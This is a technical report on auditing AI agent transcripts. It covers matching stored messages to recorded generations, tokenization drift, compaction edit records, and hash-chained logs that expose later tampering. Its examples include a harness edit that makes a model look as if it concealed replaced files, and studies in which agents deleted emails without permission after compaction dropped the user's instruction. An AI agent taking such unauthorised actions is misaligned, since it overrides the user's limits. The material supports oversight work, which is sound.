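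Subagents need particular care because their calls can share a session with the main agent's. Du and colleagues found such mixing in 6.3% of cases. After they gave each subagent its own session, they found none, but they checked only 27 trials. If the 6.3% refers to trials, there would be about a 17% chance of seeing no mixing in 27 trials even if the change had no effect (0.937²⁷ ≈ 0.17). The design itself is better evidence that the change works, because separate capture sessions leave no obvious way for a subagent's tokens to enter the main agent's record.

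Claude Code gives a subagent the same session ID as its parent, so the session ID cannot distinguish their records. A field that appears to mark subagent records is missing from 28.7% of records in the main transcripts. Apache SkyWalking instead assigns each record to an agent by the file that contains it. The agent IDs in the file names and the records agreed in all 2,686 subagent files it scanned.

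A search of the main subagent folder found 107 subagent transcripts, while a search that included its workflow subfolders found 2,910. A reviewer who searched only the main folder would miss 96.3% of them. If the proxy had recorded all the calls, the replies in the missed transcripts would look like unused generations, and the reviewer might suspect a mass deletion.

### Treatment of flagged messages

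In training, developers can treat a flagged message as Polar treats added tokens: they keep it as context if the model read it, but do not train on it. Du and colleagues express the log-probability of a run as a sum over the tokens that the model sampled. In simplified form,

log π(run) = Σ log π(*a* | *c*)

where *a* is a sampled token and *c* is everything the model had in its input at that moment, including the part of the reply it had already written. A harness's message can be part of *c* but never counts as *a*. In the invented run, a trainer would use all of G3's sampled tokens in place of the edited text in A4. It would have no tokens to use for A3 or A6.

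The context can also be uncertain. If Du and colleagues cannot align the history reliably, they exclude the affected content rather than rebuild it from the altered transcript. They also exclude histories that a harness has actually rewritten or cut short, for example through compaction. Song and colleagues discard a whole run if its number of leaves exceeds a set limit, because so many forks usually mean repeated or failed generation. Losing some data is acceptable in training because developers can produce more runs.

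Developers can also test the matches numerically. Du and colleagues recompute the log-probability of each captured token and compare it with the value recorded during the run. Attaching tokens to the wrong history should make the two values agree less. The median correlation was at least 0.998 for each of three harnesses. The test needs the model's weights, so customers of a commercial model cannot run it.

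It is better for an evaluator to leave the flagged message visible, mark its source, and exclude it from the judgement of the model's conduct. Later turns may respond to the message, and deleting it would make them harder to understand. For A4, the evaluator should score the full text of G3, which disclosed the replaced files. A judge who saw only the stored transcript would penalise the model for a concealment and a false denial that it did not produce.

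The evaluator then uses the recorded inputs to decide what to do with the rest of the run. If the flagged message was never in the model's input, the model's later replies are still valid evidence about the planned test. If it was, the model still generated those replies, but under conditions the evaluator did not intend, so the evaluator should repeat the run or report it separately. The evaluator should also mention unused generations, because success on a third attempt is a different result from success on the first.

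Evaluators should publish the number of flagged messages together with the number they checked. Ten unmatched messages would make a result unusable if only 20 were checked, but might not matter if 20,000 were. Sessionizer does this only partially, because it stores each unresolved reference but prints totals only for tool calls and subagent launches.

An auditor should discard nothing, keeping the stored message, the closest generation, the surrounding inputs and the reason for the match or failure. Sessionizer is a useful example of how to handle missing evidence. It records a missing tool result as open. If the result turns up later, it marks the entry as resolved and keeps the earlier state in the history.

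An unmatched message may be an inserted turn or a real reply whose trace was lost. The auditor can check whether the proxy was running at the time, search for other calls missing around then, and ask the provider to look up any surviving response ID. Transcripts can also go missing through routine cleanup, because Claude Code deletes old ones and does not remove all of a session's files together. In one count by Apache SkyWalking, this had left 12 of 41 Claude Code session folders with subagents' files but no main transcript. Of 345 sessions listed in the prompt history, 330 had no transcript left. Auditors can avoid this loss by copying the files soon after the run.

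## Why do untampered transcripts fail to match?

A stored message can differ from its recorded generation even when nobody edited the transcript and no trace is missing. The harness turns a reply into structured fields and later turns those fields back into text and tokens for the next call, and each conversion can change something. A strict comparison flags these changes along with real edits. While training agents, He et al. observed changes caused by chat templates, re-encoding and tool-call handlers. Re-encoding changes only the token IDs, but templates and tool-call handlers can also change the text.

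### Templates that change earlier turns

A chat template does not always render a whole history as the sum of its parts. In He and colleagues' notation,

Template(*A* ‖ *B*) ≠ Template(*A*) ‖ Template(*B*)

where *A* and *B* are consecutive parts of the conversation.

Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) gives an example from Qwen3. When a conversation ends with a tool call, Qwen3's template puts an empty reasoning block before the call. Once a tool result follows the call, the template leaves the block out. The model's next prompt therefore differs from the earlier rendering, although no message has changed.

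Hugging Face tested 19 model families, and only Qwen3's template changed earlier text when a tool result followed. The test covered only tool messages, but user messages can also change earlier text. LMSYS's *No Token Left Behind* notes that the default templates of Qwen3 and Kimi K2 remove all reasoning before the last user message. Terminus-2, an agent harness, sends terminal output as user messages, so with these templates each new output removes the model's earlier reasoning from the next prompt.

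Reviewers can also cause mismatches by rendering a transcript with the wrong template. One Llama model can work with several templates, according to vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift*, and different frameworks may use different ones. If the same mismatch appears at the same place in every transcript, the reviewer's template is a more likely cause than tampering.

### Re-encoding that moves token boundaries

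A tokenizer always splits a given text in the same way, but a model can sample that text in other pieces. Decoding and re-encoding a reply can therefore move the token boundaries, as when "h" and "aving" became "hav" and "ing" in the earlier example. In symbols,

Tok(Decode(*a*)) ≠ *a*

where *a* is the sequence of tokens that the model sampled. This is retokenization drift. vLLM's post uses the term for all three mechanisms, but the narrow sense is more useful in an audit because it covers only the cases where the words are intact.

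Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, measured how often decoding and re-encoding a completion changes its token IDs. They sampled 2,048 completions from each of four models in three settings: addition, and mathematical word problems with and without a chat template. For the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, the token IDs changed in 4.1% and 5.2% of completions in the two word-problem settings. The rate was at most 0.39% for every other combination of model and setting. At most 0.08% of the tokens sampled in any setting differed. Of the 274 stretches that differed, 201 arose because the tokenizer merged tokens that the model had sampled separately.

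These were short, single replies, and an agent run has many more chances to drift. If replies drift independently, only about 12% of 40-reply runs would have no drift at a rate of 5.2% per reply (0.948⁴⁰ ≈ 0.12), compared with about 86% at 0.39%.

Language can also affect how often untampered transcripts fail to match. In *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2025) sent each prompt to a model 100 times and looked for identical replies with different token counts. In one example, the same German sentence took 26 tokens in one reply and 28 in another. With one GPT model, at least 7% of the Turkish and Swahili prompts produced such a pair. Because each prompt had 100 attempts, the rate per reply could be much lower. Still, a false-alarm rate measured on English transcripts may be too low for other languages.

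The commercial services that Chatzi and colleagues used for GPT, Gemini and Claude models disclosed the number of output tokens, but several did not disclose the tokens themselves. If a customer re-encodes a reply and gets a different count, that is not evidence of an edit.

### Handlers that rewrite tool calls

A model writes a tool call as text, and a parser turns it into a structured object that the harness can use. When the harness sends the call back in the next request, software turns the object back into text. In an example from LMSYS, `{"cmd":"ls"}` becomes `{"cmd": "ls"}`, with an added space. In an example from Prime Intellect's *renderers* (2026), the model writes `false` and the next prompt contains `False`. Dong and Qin constructed nine cases of tool calls that software parsed and wrote out again, and the text changed in all nine. They chose the cases themselves, so this doesn't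 show how often such changes occur in practice.

Some handlers also repair the call. According to vLLM, a parser may correct invalid JSON, and Prime Intellect found that a repair function in the coding agent OpenCode could change the tool name `Bash` to `bash`. These repairs are not tampering, but an evaluator who counts a model's malformed tool calls from the repaired transcript will miss the repaired ones and overrate the model.

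### What the 36% figure measures

He et al. report how often such breaks occurred in a real training run for a coding agent. Their system joins two calls into one training sample only if the later prompt begins with exactly the same tokens as the earlier prompt and its reply. On average, 36% of rollouts (attempts at a task) remained a single sample, and each rollout produced 2.4 samples.

Text matching would not necessarily raise a false alarm in 64% of transcripts. Subagents and summaries of the history also split rollouts, and He and colleagues do not report how many splits each cause produced. Prime Intellect describes a handoff to a subagent as discontinuous by design, because the main agent continues with only the subagent's final result. Many of the other splits may have involved different tokens for the same text, which would still match in a text comparison.

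The figure also counts rollouts instead of messages. An average of 2.4 samples per rollout means 1.4 breaks per rollout. If each rollout had 40 calls in sequence, which is within the range LMSYS considers typical for coding tasks, breaks would occur at about 3.6% of the 39 transitions between calls. This is a rough estimate, but it shows how breaks can be uncommon between calls and still affect most rollouts.

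### Keeping the original tokens

Token-in, token-out is a way of running an agent so that the model's earlier tokens return to it unchanged. LMSYS requires the prompt and reply of one turn to form an exact prefix of the next prompt:

*p*ₙ = *p*ₙ₋₁ ‖ *a*ₙ₋₁ ‖ *u*ₙ₋₁

As in Polar's joined sequences, *p* is a prompt, *a* a reply and *u* whatever the harness or template adds. Hugging Face reduces the method to one rule, "never re-encode tokens you've decoded", and implements it as follows:

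1. The software adds the sampled tokens to a running buffer.
2. It decodes them into text to find any tool call, but does not put that text back into the buffer.
3. It runs the tool and converts only the result into tokens. To get the right markers around the result, it renders a dummy conversation with and without a tool message and takes the difference.
4. It adds those tokens to the buffer and sends the whole buffer as the next prompt.

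*ProRL Agent* (2026) describes a training system that similarly preserves the original token IDs of earlier assistant turns. The method needs an inference engine that accepts and returns tokens, so customers of a service that accepts only messages cannot use it.

Miles, an open-source training system, applies the method to harnesses that send ordinary messages. According to RadixArk's *Miles v0.1* (2026), a server between the harness and the engine keeps the tokens from each completed turn. When the harness resends its history, the server compares the messages with those it has stored, reuses the stored tokens, and tokenizes only the new part.

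This removes most drift, but it complicates an audit. If the harness changes `false` to `False` in its history, Miles can treat the two calls as the same and send the model the original tokens. The model's input then contains `false` while the harness's transcript contains `False`. The auditor needs the tokens that reached the engine, because even the harness's outgoing request may not match them.

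After each rollout, Miles compares its token buffer with a fresh rendering of the full message list. According to LMSYS, it first splits both sequences at the special tokens that mark message boundaries and checks that these tokens agree. It then decodes the tokens between them and compares the text. If the model sampled "Hello" as "Hel" and "lo", the check still passes because the text is the same. An extra message makes the check fail because it adds boundary tokens.

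Miles logs differences in assistant text as non-critical, because models produce stray spaces and unclosed reasoning blocks that a template would render differently. It allows no other differences. This makes sense for finding faults in Miles, but an auditor cares most about changes to the assistant text. If a harness cut a sentence from an assistant message, as in message A4 of the earlier example, Miles would log the cut as non-critical, like a stray newline.

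### Why restoring the original tokens can mislead

When re-encoding has changed a reply's tokens in the next prompt, it might seem more faithful to put the sampled tokens back into the recorded prompt. He and colleagues explain why this is wrong. Write *â*₁ for the version of the first reply that the second prompt actually contained:

actual prompt: *p*₂ = *p*₁ ‖ *â*₁ ‖ *u*₁
altered prompt: *p̃*₂ = *p*₁ ‖ *a*₁ ‖ *u*₁

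The model generated its second reply from *p*₂. It never received the altered prompt *p̃*₂, which contains the correct tokens for the first reply. Inserting those tokens after generation changes only the record. Token-in, token-out avoids the problem because the model receives the original tokens.

According to He and colleagues, the training systems AReaL and verl Uni-Agent make such replacements when the text is the same, but Polar does not. However, the joined sequences that Xu and colleagues describe use the sampled tokens, which seems to have the same effect whenever the next prompt contained a different version.

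Token boundaries can affect training even if the text is identical. In Dong and Qin's experiments with Qwen2.5-0.5B, splitting about one token in 25 changed a training update 0.556 times as much as using a different batch of data did. The effect on the finished model is less clear. Models trained on the original tokens did better than models trained with a tenth of the tokens split in 14 of 18 paired runs, but the 95% interval for the average difference, −1.2 to 3.8 percentage points, includes zero. Both split rates are far higher than the drift that Dong and Qin measured. Dong and Qin also cite other researchers' finding that a model that refuses an unsafe request can answer it when the same text is tokenized in an unusual way, which may be more relevant to safety investigators.

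Restoring text that a template removed is a more serious mistake. For example, a model might consider deleting a file while reasoning, then decide against it. The template removes the reasoning, the user asks whether the model ever considered deleting the file, and the model says no. If an auditor puts the reasoning back into the prompt, the answer looks like a lie, even though the reasoning was not in the actual prompt when the model answered.

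### Token IDs, raw text or normalised text

| Comparison | What it catches | What it wrongly flags | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token IDs | Any change to the tokens | Re-encoding, template changes and reformatted tool calls | No change within the message |
| Raw text | Any change to the characters | Template changes and reformatted tool calls | Different tokens for the same text |
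| Normalised text | Changes to wording or to parsed tool arguments | Rewrites that no rule covers | Edits that a rule treats as formatting |

A genuine reply copied to another place in the transcript passes all three comparisons, so the reviewer still has to check each generation's input.

Normalisation needs the most care. The training library verl offers two settings for its own tokenization check, as verl's *Multi-turn Rollout Support* explains. The strict setting warns of any difference, and the other ignores differences in spaces, tabs and line breaks. The looser setting would be risky for an audit of a coding agent. Take this Python code:

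```
if expired:
    log(name)
    delete(name)
```

If someone removes the four spaces before `delete(name)`, the program deletes the file whether or not it has expired. A comparison that ignores spaces would treat the two versions as the same.

Miles has three settings for deciding whether a returned message matches a stored one. The strictest compares the role, content, reasoning and tool calls. The next allows the JSON in tool arguments to be formatted differently if its content is the same, but still requires the call identifiers, function names and order to match. The loosest compares only the role and visible text. RadixArk warns that many tool calls have no visible text, so under this setting a command to list files could match a command to delete them. Miles would then silently keep the stored call instead of the one in the harness's history.

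The middle setting is probably the best model for an auditor's normalisation rules. It still makes sense to compare token IDs first where they exist, then raw text, and to normalise only the turns that remain unmatched. The report should state which comparison produced each match, because identical tokens are stronger evidence than arguments that match after parsing.

### The cost of a small error rate

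Even a low rate of false mismatches can overwhelm reviewers when real insertions are rare. Suppose an evaluator checks 1,000 transcripts with 100 assistant messages each, and ten of those messages were inserted. If the check finds all ten but also wrongly flags 0.5% of the messages, reviewers will have about 500 false flags to sort through along with the ten real ones. These numbers are illustrative, since none of the measurements above gives a false-alarm rate for text matching in agent transcripts.

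The evaluator has 100,000 messages, so the check produces about 500 false flags. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, is

10 / (10 + 500) ≈ 2%

The chance that an untampered transcript contains at least one false flag is

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

A rule that rejected any transcript with a flag would discard nearly 400 of the 1,000 transcripts, almost all of them untampered. At five minutes per flag, reviewing all 510 flags would take more than 42 hours. To reach 50% precision without sorting the flags, the evaluator would need a false mismatch rate of about one message in 10,000.

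The 39% figure depends on false flags occurring independently. Chatzi and colleagues found that in longer German translations, once a GPT model had split a word into unusual pieces, it typically split that word the same way again. Token mismatches would then cluster, so the same 500 flags would affect fewer transcripts.

### Sorting mismatches by cause

The evaluator can reduce manual review by first testing each mismatch against known causes. *T1* (2026), a paper on training terminal agents, similarly classifies token positions in a training sequence as exactly aligned, re-tokenized or placeholder. For an audit, the test should show that a known cause reproduces the difference, not merely that it is a plausible explanation.

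| Suspected cause | Evidence that confirms it |
|---|---|
| Re-encoding | Both token sequences decode to exactly the same text |
| Template change | The model's own template produces the same change from the recorded history |
| Reformatted tool call | The harness's parser and formatter turn the raw output into the stored call |
| Correction at a message boundary | The difference matches a correction that the software is known to make for that model |
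| Repair by the harness | The harness logged the repair, with the call before and after it |

Systems such as Miles make the boundary corrections. GLM-4.7, for example, ends a reply with a token that also opens the next message. If the harness then adds a message with a different role, Miles replaces that token with the correct one. Other software needs its own entries in the table, such as one for the hidden tags that Inspect added when it reloaded messages. A logged compaction explains a shorter history.

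If these tests explain 95% of the 500 false flags, the reviewer is left with 25 false flags and ten insertions. Precision rises from 2% to about 29%, and the work takes about three hours. About 2.5% of untampered transcripts still contain an unexplained flag. If the tests explained 98% of the false flags, precision would be 50%.

These gains depend on the tests not classifying real insertions as harmless. A test that reproduces the difference is fairly unlikely to make this mistake, because an inserted message has no generation from which the software could reproduce it. Edits are easier to miss. A rule that treated all spacing differences as harmless would accept the Python example, whereas a test that ran the harness's actual formatter would accept it only if the formatter removed those four spaces.

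Spot checks can't make up for a loose rule. If the evaluator checked 50 of the 475 explained flags and found no errors, more than 20 of the other 425 explanations could still plausibly be wrong, which is twice the number of insertions in the example.

Some differences cannot be reproduced later because the repair code has changed or the harness did not keep the original call. Prime Intellect advises developers to keep repairs made for execution out of the model's history and to record any rewrite of that history as an explicit event.

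## How are compaction and other declared edits logged?

After compaction, a model's next input can lack dozens of messages that are still in the stored history. If the change is recorded, an auditor can apply it to the stored history and check whether the result matches what the model received. Otherwise, the auditor would have trouble telling routine compaction from someone deleting part of the conversation.

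### What each form of compaction changes

UK AISI's *Compaction* describes four ways Inspect can shorten a history. By default, Inspect does this when the input reaches 90% of the context window, the most text the model can take in at once.

| Strategy | What the model receives | Effect on reconciliation |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | System and input messages, then a summary in place of the conversation | The summary call looks like an unused generation, and the summary matches no stored message |
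| Edit | The same conversation without older reasoning and tool results | Some messages differ from their stored copies |
| Trim | System and input messages, then the most recent part of the conversation (80% of messages by default) | The remaining messages match, but the history has a gap |
| Native | The provider's own compressed version of the conversation | The client may have no text to compare |

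A fifth, automatic setting uses the provider's compaction where it exists and a summary elsewhere, so the log has to show which one ran.

All these strategies change only what the model receives, while the agent keeps the full history. An auditor can still compare each stored reply with its generation, and needs the edit record only to compare the inputs.

Trimming and clearing follow fixed rules, so an auditor who knows the settings and software version should be able to repeat them exactly. Running a model again could produce a different summary, so the harness has to save the one it used. It should also save the name of the model that wrote the summary, because Inspect can use a different model for this. When a run compacts more than once, Inspect summarises only what came after the previous summary. A mistake in the first summary can therefore persist, since the summariser doesn't reread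 the messages that would correct it.

Inspect can also warn the model to save important information to files before compaction. Afterwards, it clears the saved content from the message history and leaves a note of what the model saved. If the model wrote a page of notes in a tool call, later inputs would presumably contain the call without the notes, which would look like an edited turn unless the log recorded why they were missing.

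Native compaction is the hardest form to audit. When UK AISI wrote the page, the option covered Claude 4.6 and OpenAI models that use the Responses API. UK AISI calls the result a "provider-specific representation" and does not specify whether the client can read it. If the client can read it, an auditor can examine it like any other summary. If not, the client can still save the returned data and show that the next request contained it, but this doesn't reveal what information the data gave the model. Readability may vary by provider, so the edit record should state whether the content was readable.

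### What an edit record needs

The record below describes an invented compaction, with shortened fingerprints.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Type | Summary replacement, automatic at 90% of the context window |
| Time | 12 November 2026, 14:03:27 UTC |
| Author | Harness compactor, version 2.3 |
| Place in the run | Run 18, closes segment 1 and opens segment 2 |
| History before | 42 messages, SHA-256 `7c1e…` |
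| History after | 9 messages, SHA-256 `e90b…` |
| Messages removed | 3 to 36 |
| Message inserted | New message 3, role "user", SHA-256 `41aa…` |
| Generation behind the summary | Response ID `resp_211` |
| Full earlier history | `archive/run18/7c1e…` |

An auditor can check it as follows:

1. Fetch the earlier history and recompute its fingerprint.
2. Compare the inserted message with the output of `resp_211`, allowing for any fixed heading that the harness adds.
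3. Replace messages 3 to 36 with the inserted message. The result should have 42 − 34 + 1 = 9 messages and the second fingerprint.
4. Compare those nine messages with the recorded input to the next call.

If the harness had also changed message 40 without declaring it, step 3 would fail, as long as the second fingerprint was computed from the history the harness actually produced. If the fingerprint was computed from the history the harness was supposed to produce, step 4 would expose the change.

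Other edits can use the same record with small changes. Trimming doesn't involve a model generation, so the record should list the trimming settings instead of a generation. If a person edits the history by hand, the author field should name that person, not just the program.

The pointer to the earlier history is necessary because neither the summary nor the fingerprint can replace it. *KVMem* (2026), a paper on giving agents larger workspaces, explains why the summary can't. Let *C* be the compactor. Because compaction discards information, two different histories can produce the same summary:

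*C*(*H*₁) = *C*(*H*₂), although *H*₁ ≠ *H*₂

Suppose the user said "don't email the client" in *H*₁ but not in *H*₂. If the summary omits the instruction, nobody can tell from the summary which conversation took place. The fingerprint can confirm that a surviving copy is the right one, but it cannot recreate a lost copy. (Storage costs and lawful deletion belong with the protection of the log.)

### Rewrite commits in Meerkat

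Meerkat, a Rust library for running agents, handles rewrites much as version control handles changes to code. According to Meerkat's *session.rs*, the source file for its core sessions, each version of a transcript has an identifier computed from its messages with SHA-256. A rewrite creates a commit that contains:

- the identifiers of the old and new versions
- the range of messages replaced
- fingerprints of the original range and its replacement
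- the number of messages before and after
- a reason, the time and, optionally, the author

The full rewrite record also contains all the messages from both versions, so the reader doesn't have to find the earlier history elsewhere.

Meerkat checks the commit against those messages. In the invented example, 42 − 34 = 8 messages should remain, so the replacement must contain 9 − 8 = 1 message. Meerkat would also check that the two messages before the replaced range and the six after it are unchanged. It rejects a commit that changes nothing, and one whose starting version doesn't follow from the current history. The fingerprints treat an image the same way whether it is stored in the message or separately, which avoids one source of false alarms.

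The reason is free text, and none of these checks tests whether it is true. A commit labelled "compaction" could remove one embarrassing reply and still pass. A reader could find the reply in the old version, but would have to look for it. The commit also has no field to identify the generation that produced a summary. An audit log should add that field and require the author field.

When a developer wants to replace a message and continue from there, Meerkat creates an edited copy as a new session with its own ID and leaves the original session unchanged.

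Bernstein, a tool that coordinates agents, keeps a smaller record. According to its *Proactive context compaction*, when it compacts an agent's task description, it saves a receipt with fingerprints from before and after. A verification command compares these receipts with a separate journal of the run and fails if the journal contains a compaction without a valid receipt.

Bernstein also checks text for passwords and keys before sending it to the summarising model. It replaces a recognisable key with a placeholder containing the rule's name and a hash, and does not compact if it can't determine where the secret ends. The summariser may therefore receive redacted text instead of the exact history, so the redaction needs its own log entry.

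### Occamy-1.0 and undeclared changes

The Accio Team had to decide which rewritten histories were safe to train on when it developed Occamy-1.0, a model for office work and other tasks with many steps. *Open Pareto-frontier 35B Intelligence for Co-work* (2026) sets out the rule. A proxy records the exact tokens of each call, and within a segment every prompt must satisfy

*P*ₜ₊₁ = Append(*P*ₜ, *Y*ₜ, *D*ₜ)

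This is the token-in, token-out condition in different notation. *P*ₜ is the prompt at turn *t*, *Y*ₜ is the reply, and *D*ₜ is whatever arrived from outside before the next call. Append puts the new content in the harness's format.

Replacing history with a summary and pruning history are the two kinds of rewrite that can break the equation without disqualifying the run. The adapter that connects the harness to the training system must declare the rewrite. The declaration closes the current segment and starts another from the new prompt. The record includes the type of rewrite, the prompt prefixes before and after it, and the source of any inserted summary.

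If the prefix changes without explanation, the Accio Team keeps the episode (one attempt at a task) for audit but excludes it from training. Suppose prompt 12 lacks an assistant reply that was in prompt 11. If the adapter declared that it had pruned the reply, the team could train on the segments before and after the edit. If nothing explained the gap, the team would exclude the whole episode, even though the proxy had recorded every token. The team treats an episode the same way if tokenization, rendering or token capture fails.

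This is stricter than the practice of Du and colleagues, who exclude only the content they cannot align. It discards some usable data, but a harness that made one unexplained change may have made others. An auditor would probably want to read the excluded episodes first.

Files remain changed and messages remain sent even when a rewrite removes the tool calls responsible from the model's history. A reviewer who reads only the last segment could see that a file was deleted but not find the command that deleted it. The Accio Team therefore keeps all the segments of a run under one episode.

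### MOLT's automatic segments

*MOLT* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a training framework that works even with harnesses that declare no edits. It uses a prefix test like Polar's, in which a capture server opens a new segment whenever a prompt does not begin with the tokens already recorded. All segments from a run share one reward, and the harness needs no changes, so MOLT can train agents whose compaction code only the vendor can inspect.

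This is enough for training because each reply stays with the context in which the model produced it. An auditor also needs to know why the context changed, but MOLT would open a new segment whether the harness summarised old messages, an operator deleted a damaging reply or, presumably, retokenization drift altered one token.

Neither system's prefix test detects a false assistant message added at the end of the history. In MOLT, the new prompt still begins with the recorded tokens. In Occamy's equation, the message is part of *D*ₜ, which explicitly includes messages inserted by the harness. The token records would show that the model did not sample the message, but no new segment would begin.

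The two methods work better together because an auditor can automatically find every break in the token sequence, then look for the matching declaration. A break or declaration without its counterpart needs an explanation. A declaration may have no matching break because the harness logged a compaction that it never applied, or because the run ended before another call.

### Why a summary has two origins

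A compaction summary is model output when the model writes it and outside input when the harness puts it into a later prompt. *QwenGyre* (Wang, Zhou et al., 2026) shows how to record it in both roles. QwenGyre trains models on runs that can last for hours and use hundreds of model calls, so compaction is routine.

Let *H* be the full history, *r* the request to summarise it, and *s* the summary. Let *q* be the fixed instructions and *k* the recent messages that the harness kept, if any. The two calls are then

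*s* ~ π(· | *H* ‖ *r*)

*a* ~ π(· | *q* ‖ *s* ‖ *k*)

where π is the model and *a* is its next reply. The order of the second prompt varies between harnesses. The words in *s* may be identical in both lines, but the model sampled them only in the first.

QwenGyre represents the run as a tree. The summary call forms a branch, and the harness copies the summary into the context that follows compaction. Like Polar, QwenGyre masks tokens that came from outside the model, so training can use the summary's tokens on the summary branch but not in the later prompt, where the harness supplied them. The mask also covers any other assistant text that the harness inserted.

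QwenGyre leaves some summaries out of training because it limits the number of paths it takes from each run, five by default, and for each agent prefers the path that works on the task to the one that summarises. It keeps the execution records separately from the training samples, so an auditor could still find the omitted summaries there.

Occamy-1.0 follows the same principle. During reinforcement learning, the model writes the summaries itself and is trained on those tokens. During the earlier supervised training, the harness wrote the summaries, so the developers kept them as context but did not train the model to reproduce them.

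During reconciliation, the edit record should link the inserted summary to the call that generated it. If the harness stores the summary under the assistant role, its text will match that call's output, but the preceding history won't match that call's input. The auditor should label the summary as an inserted copy of a generation, not as a reply to the user. This matters if the summary contains a false statement such as "The user approved the deletion," because the model wrote those words while summarising and a later call received them as an account of what had happened.

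### Whether the summary is faithful

Even a perfect edit record doesn't guarantee a good summary. The fingerprints establish which text replaced which messages, but that text may still omit an instruction, change its meaning or add something nobody said.

Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, divide an agent's work into eight kinds of state transfer, including compaction, tool results, memory writes and rollbacks, and propose a log record for each. The compaction record lists which identifiers and user constraints survived each pass, and contains a pointer to the full transcript and its hash. A program can check identifiers such as file names by searching for the same string. Checking a constraint usually requires a model, because differently worded constraints, such as "ask before deleting" and "get approval for deletions", can mean nearly the same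 thing. Shah and Kathrotia would log the checking model's prompt and output, then use a fixed rule to block or repair a summary that lacks a constraint.

Shah and Kathrotia tested the design on 240 runs of their own test system, planting faults in half of them. Checks that needed no model found 91.7% of the faulty runs (110 of 120) and missed only constraints that had been lost through paraphrasing. The full set of checks found 98.3% (118 of 120). Neither set raised any false alarms. They say that nobody has measured the cost or recall of the constraint check on real failures.

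*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that compaction retained constraints at an average rate of 17%. For their test suite, ConPACT, the researchers wrote 15 constraints and placed each one in 150 long histories, 50 each for chat, tool use and research. They then compacted the histories and asked another model whether the constraint was still there.

The 17% is a poor estimate for any particular agent. Most of the compactors were open-weight models, some of them small. Two of the methods compared do not use a language model to write a summary, and neither kept any of the constraints. GPT-5.4-mini kept between 6.7% and 98%, depending on the setting. In the chat setting, each history joined about 128 unrelated conversations and the constraint appeared only once, at the beginning, so a compactor could reasonably have treated it as part of a conversation that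 had ended.

The ConPACT study also tested 126 constraints that were already in GitHub issues given to coding agents, and no compactor kept more than 28.6% of them. In a separate experiment, a user asked an agent to suggest emails to delete but not to act without permission. The agent deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction, then deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions afterwards. It deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary omitted the instruction (37%) and in two of the 25 where the summary kept it (8%). One model and one scripted task can't give a general rate, but the results show that losing an instruction during compaction can lead to an unauthorised action.

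Stronger models seem to lose less during compaction, but still enough to matter. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) tested three frontier models with five compaction strategies in the coding harness OpenCode. On one benchmark, the first summary dropped an average of about a third of the rules against cheating, and further compactions dropped more. In real coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work or what to avoid about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. An agent can often recover the state of its work from files, but a prohibition may exist only in the conversation.

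Shah and Kathrotia go further and suggest that rewriting, not shortening, causes the loss. They rely partly on a 2025 study by Lindenbauer and colleagues, which found that replacing old tool results with placeholders worked about as well as summarising, judged by the number of coding tasks solved. But that comparison didn't measure whether constraints were retained. ConPACT also provides a counterexample, because keeping only the five most recent turns rewrites nothing but retained almost none of the constraints placed in the histories. Whether the user's own messages are kept seems likely to matter more than the method. Replacing tool results with placeholders doesn't affect those messages. Inspect's summaries also keep the input messages, but an instruction that the user gives later in the run may be more likely to be lost.

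Summaries can also change a constraint instead of dropping it. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) reports 15 runs in which a summary restated the task with a different meaning. As a remedy, it has a model check each summary entry against the earlier history and remove unsupported ones. This can remove an invented approval but can't restore a missing prohibition. The inserted summary may then differ from the generated one, so the log should include both.

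Task results also suggest that compaction loses useful information. *CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used 200 tasks that agents had solved in all three screening runs without compaction. Average accuracy after compaction was 56.7%, and the best model reached 68.5%. This selection probably exaggerates the drop somewhat but is unlikely to explain all of it.

Training does not necessarily correct these omissions. *CompactionRL* (2026) rewards a summary based on whether the agent completes the task, and it found that this training made summaries more detailed. Occamy-1.0 follows the same method, and its developers add no separate reward for summary quality. A summary that dropped "ask before deleting" could still earn the full reward if the grader checked only that the inbox was tidy.

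When an agent breaks a rule after compaction, the summary may have dropped the rule, or the model may have failed to follow a rule that was still in its input. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, a study of 12 models, found that compliance with rules about what not to do fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16, and attributes the drop to the rule competing with more and more text for the model's attention. The recorded input shows whether the rule was still present when the agent broke it. If it was missing, the edit record shows whether compaction removed it.

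The most practical way to protect constraints during compaction is to keep them outside the summary. In the ConPACT study, Wang and colleagues extracted the user's constraints in a separate step and appended them to the compacted history, which raised retention above 90% in all three of their main settings. A harness that does this should log the extracted list with the edit record and link each constraint to the user message it came from. An auditor can then check the short list against those messages and read the full earlier history only in disputed cases.

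## How is the log protected against later changes?

The comparisons so far are reliable only if nobody has changed the traces and edit records to match an altered transcript. A hash chain, in which each log entry includes a fingerprint of the entry before it, can expose such changes if the auditor can check the chain against a record that the editor could not alter.

### How a hash chain works

The fingerprints are hashes, like those in the vCon and compaction records, and nobody knows a practical way to find different data with the same SHA-256 hash. If *r*ᵢ is record *i*, its hash in the chain is

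*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *i* ‖ *r*ᵢ)

where H is the hash function. The first entry uses a fixed starting value because it has no predecessor. To verify the log, a program recomputes each hash from the record and the stored hash before it, then compares the result with the hash stored for that entry.

Suppose a log has four records, and record 2 contains the reply "I moved 12 reports. Two of them replaced existing files." Someone deletes the second sentence. The table shows the stored hashes as invented four-character values.

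| What the editor changes | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | *h*₃ | *h*₄ | Check that fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3fa2 | 91c7 | d05e | 68bb | None |
| Record 2 | 3fa2 | 91c7 | d05e | 68bb | Entry 2, because the shorter record gives c41d |
| Record 2 and *h*₂ | 3fa2 | c41d | d05e | 68bb | Entry 3, because the new *h*₂ gives 7e90 |
| Record 2 and every hash from *h*₂ on | 3fa2 | c41d | 7e90 | b326 | None |

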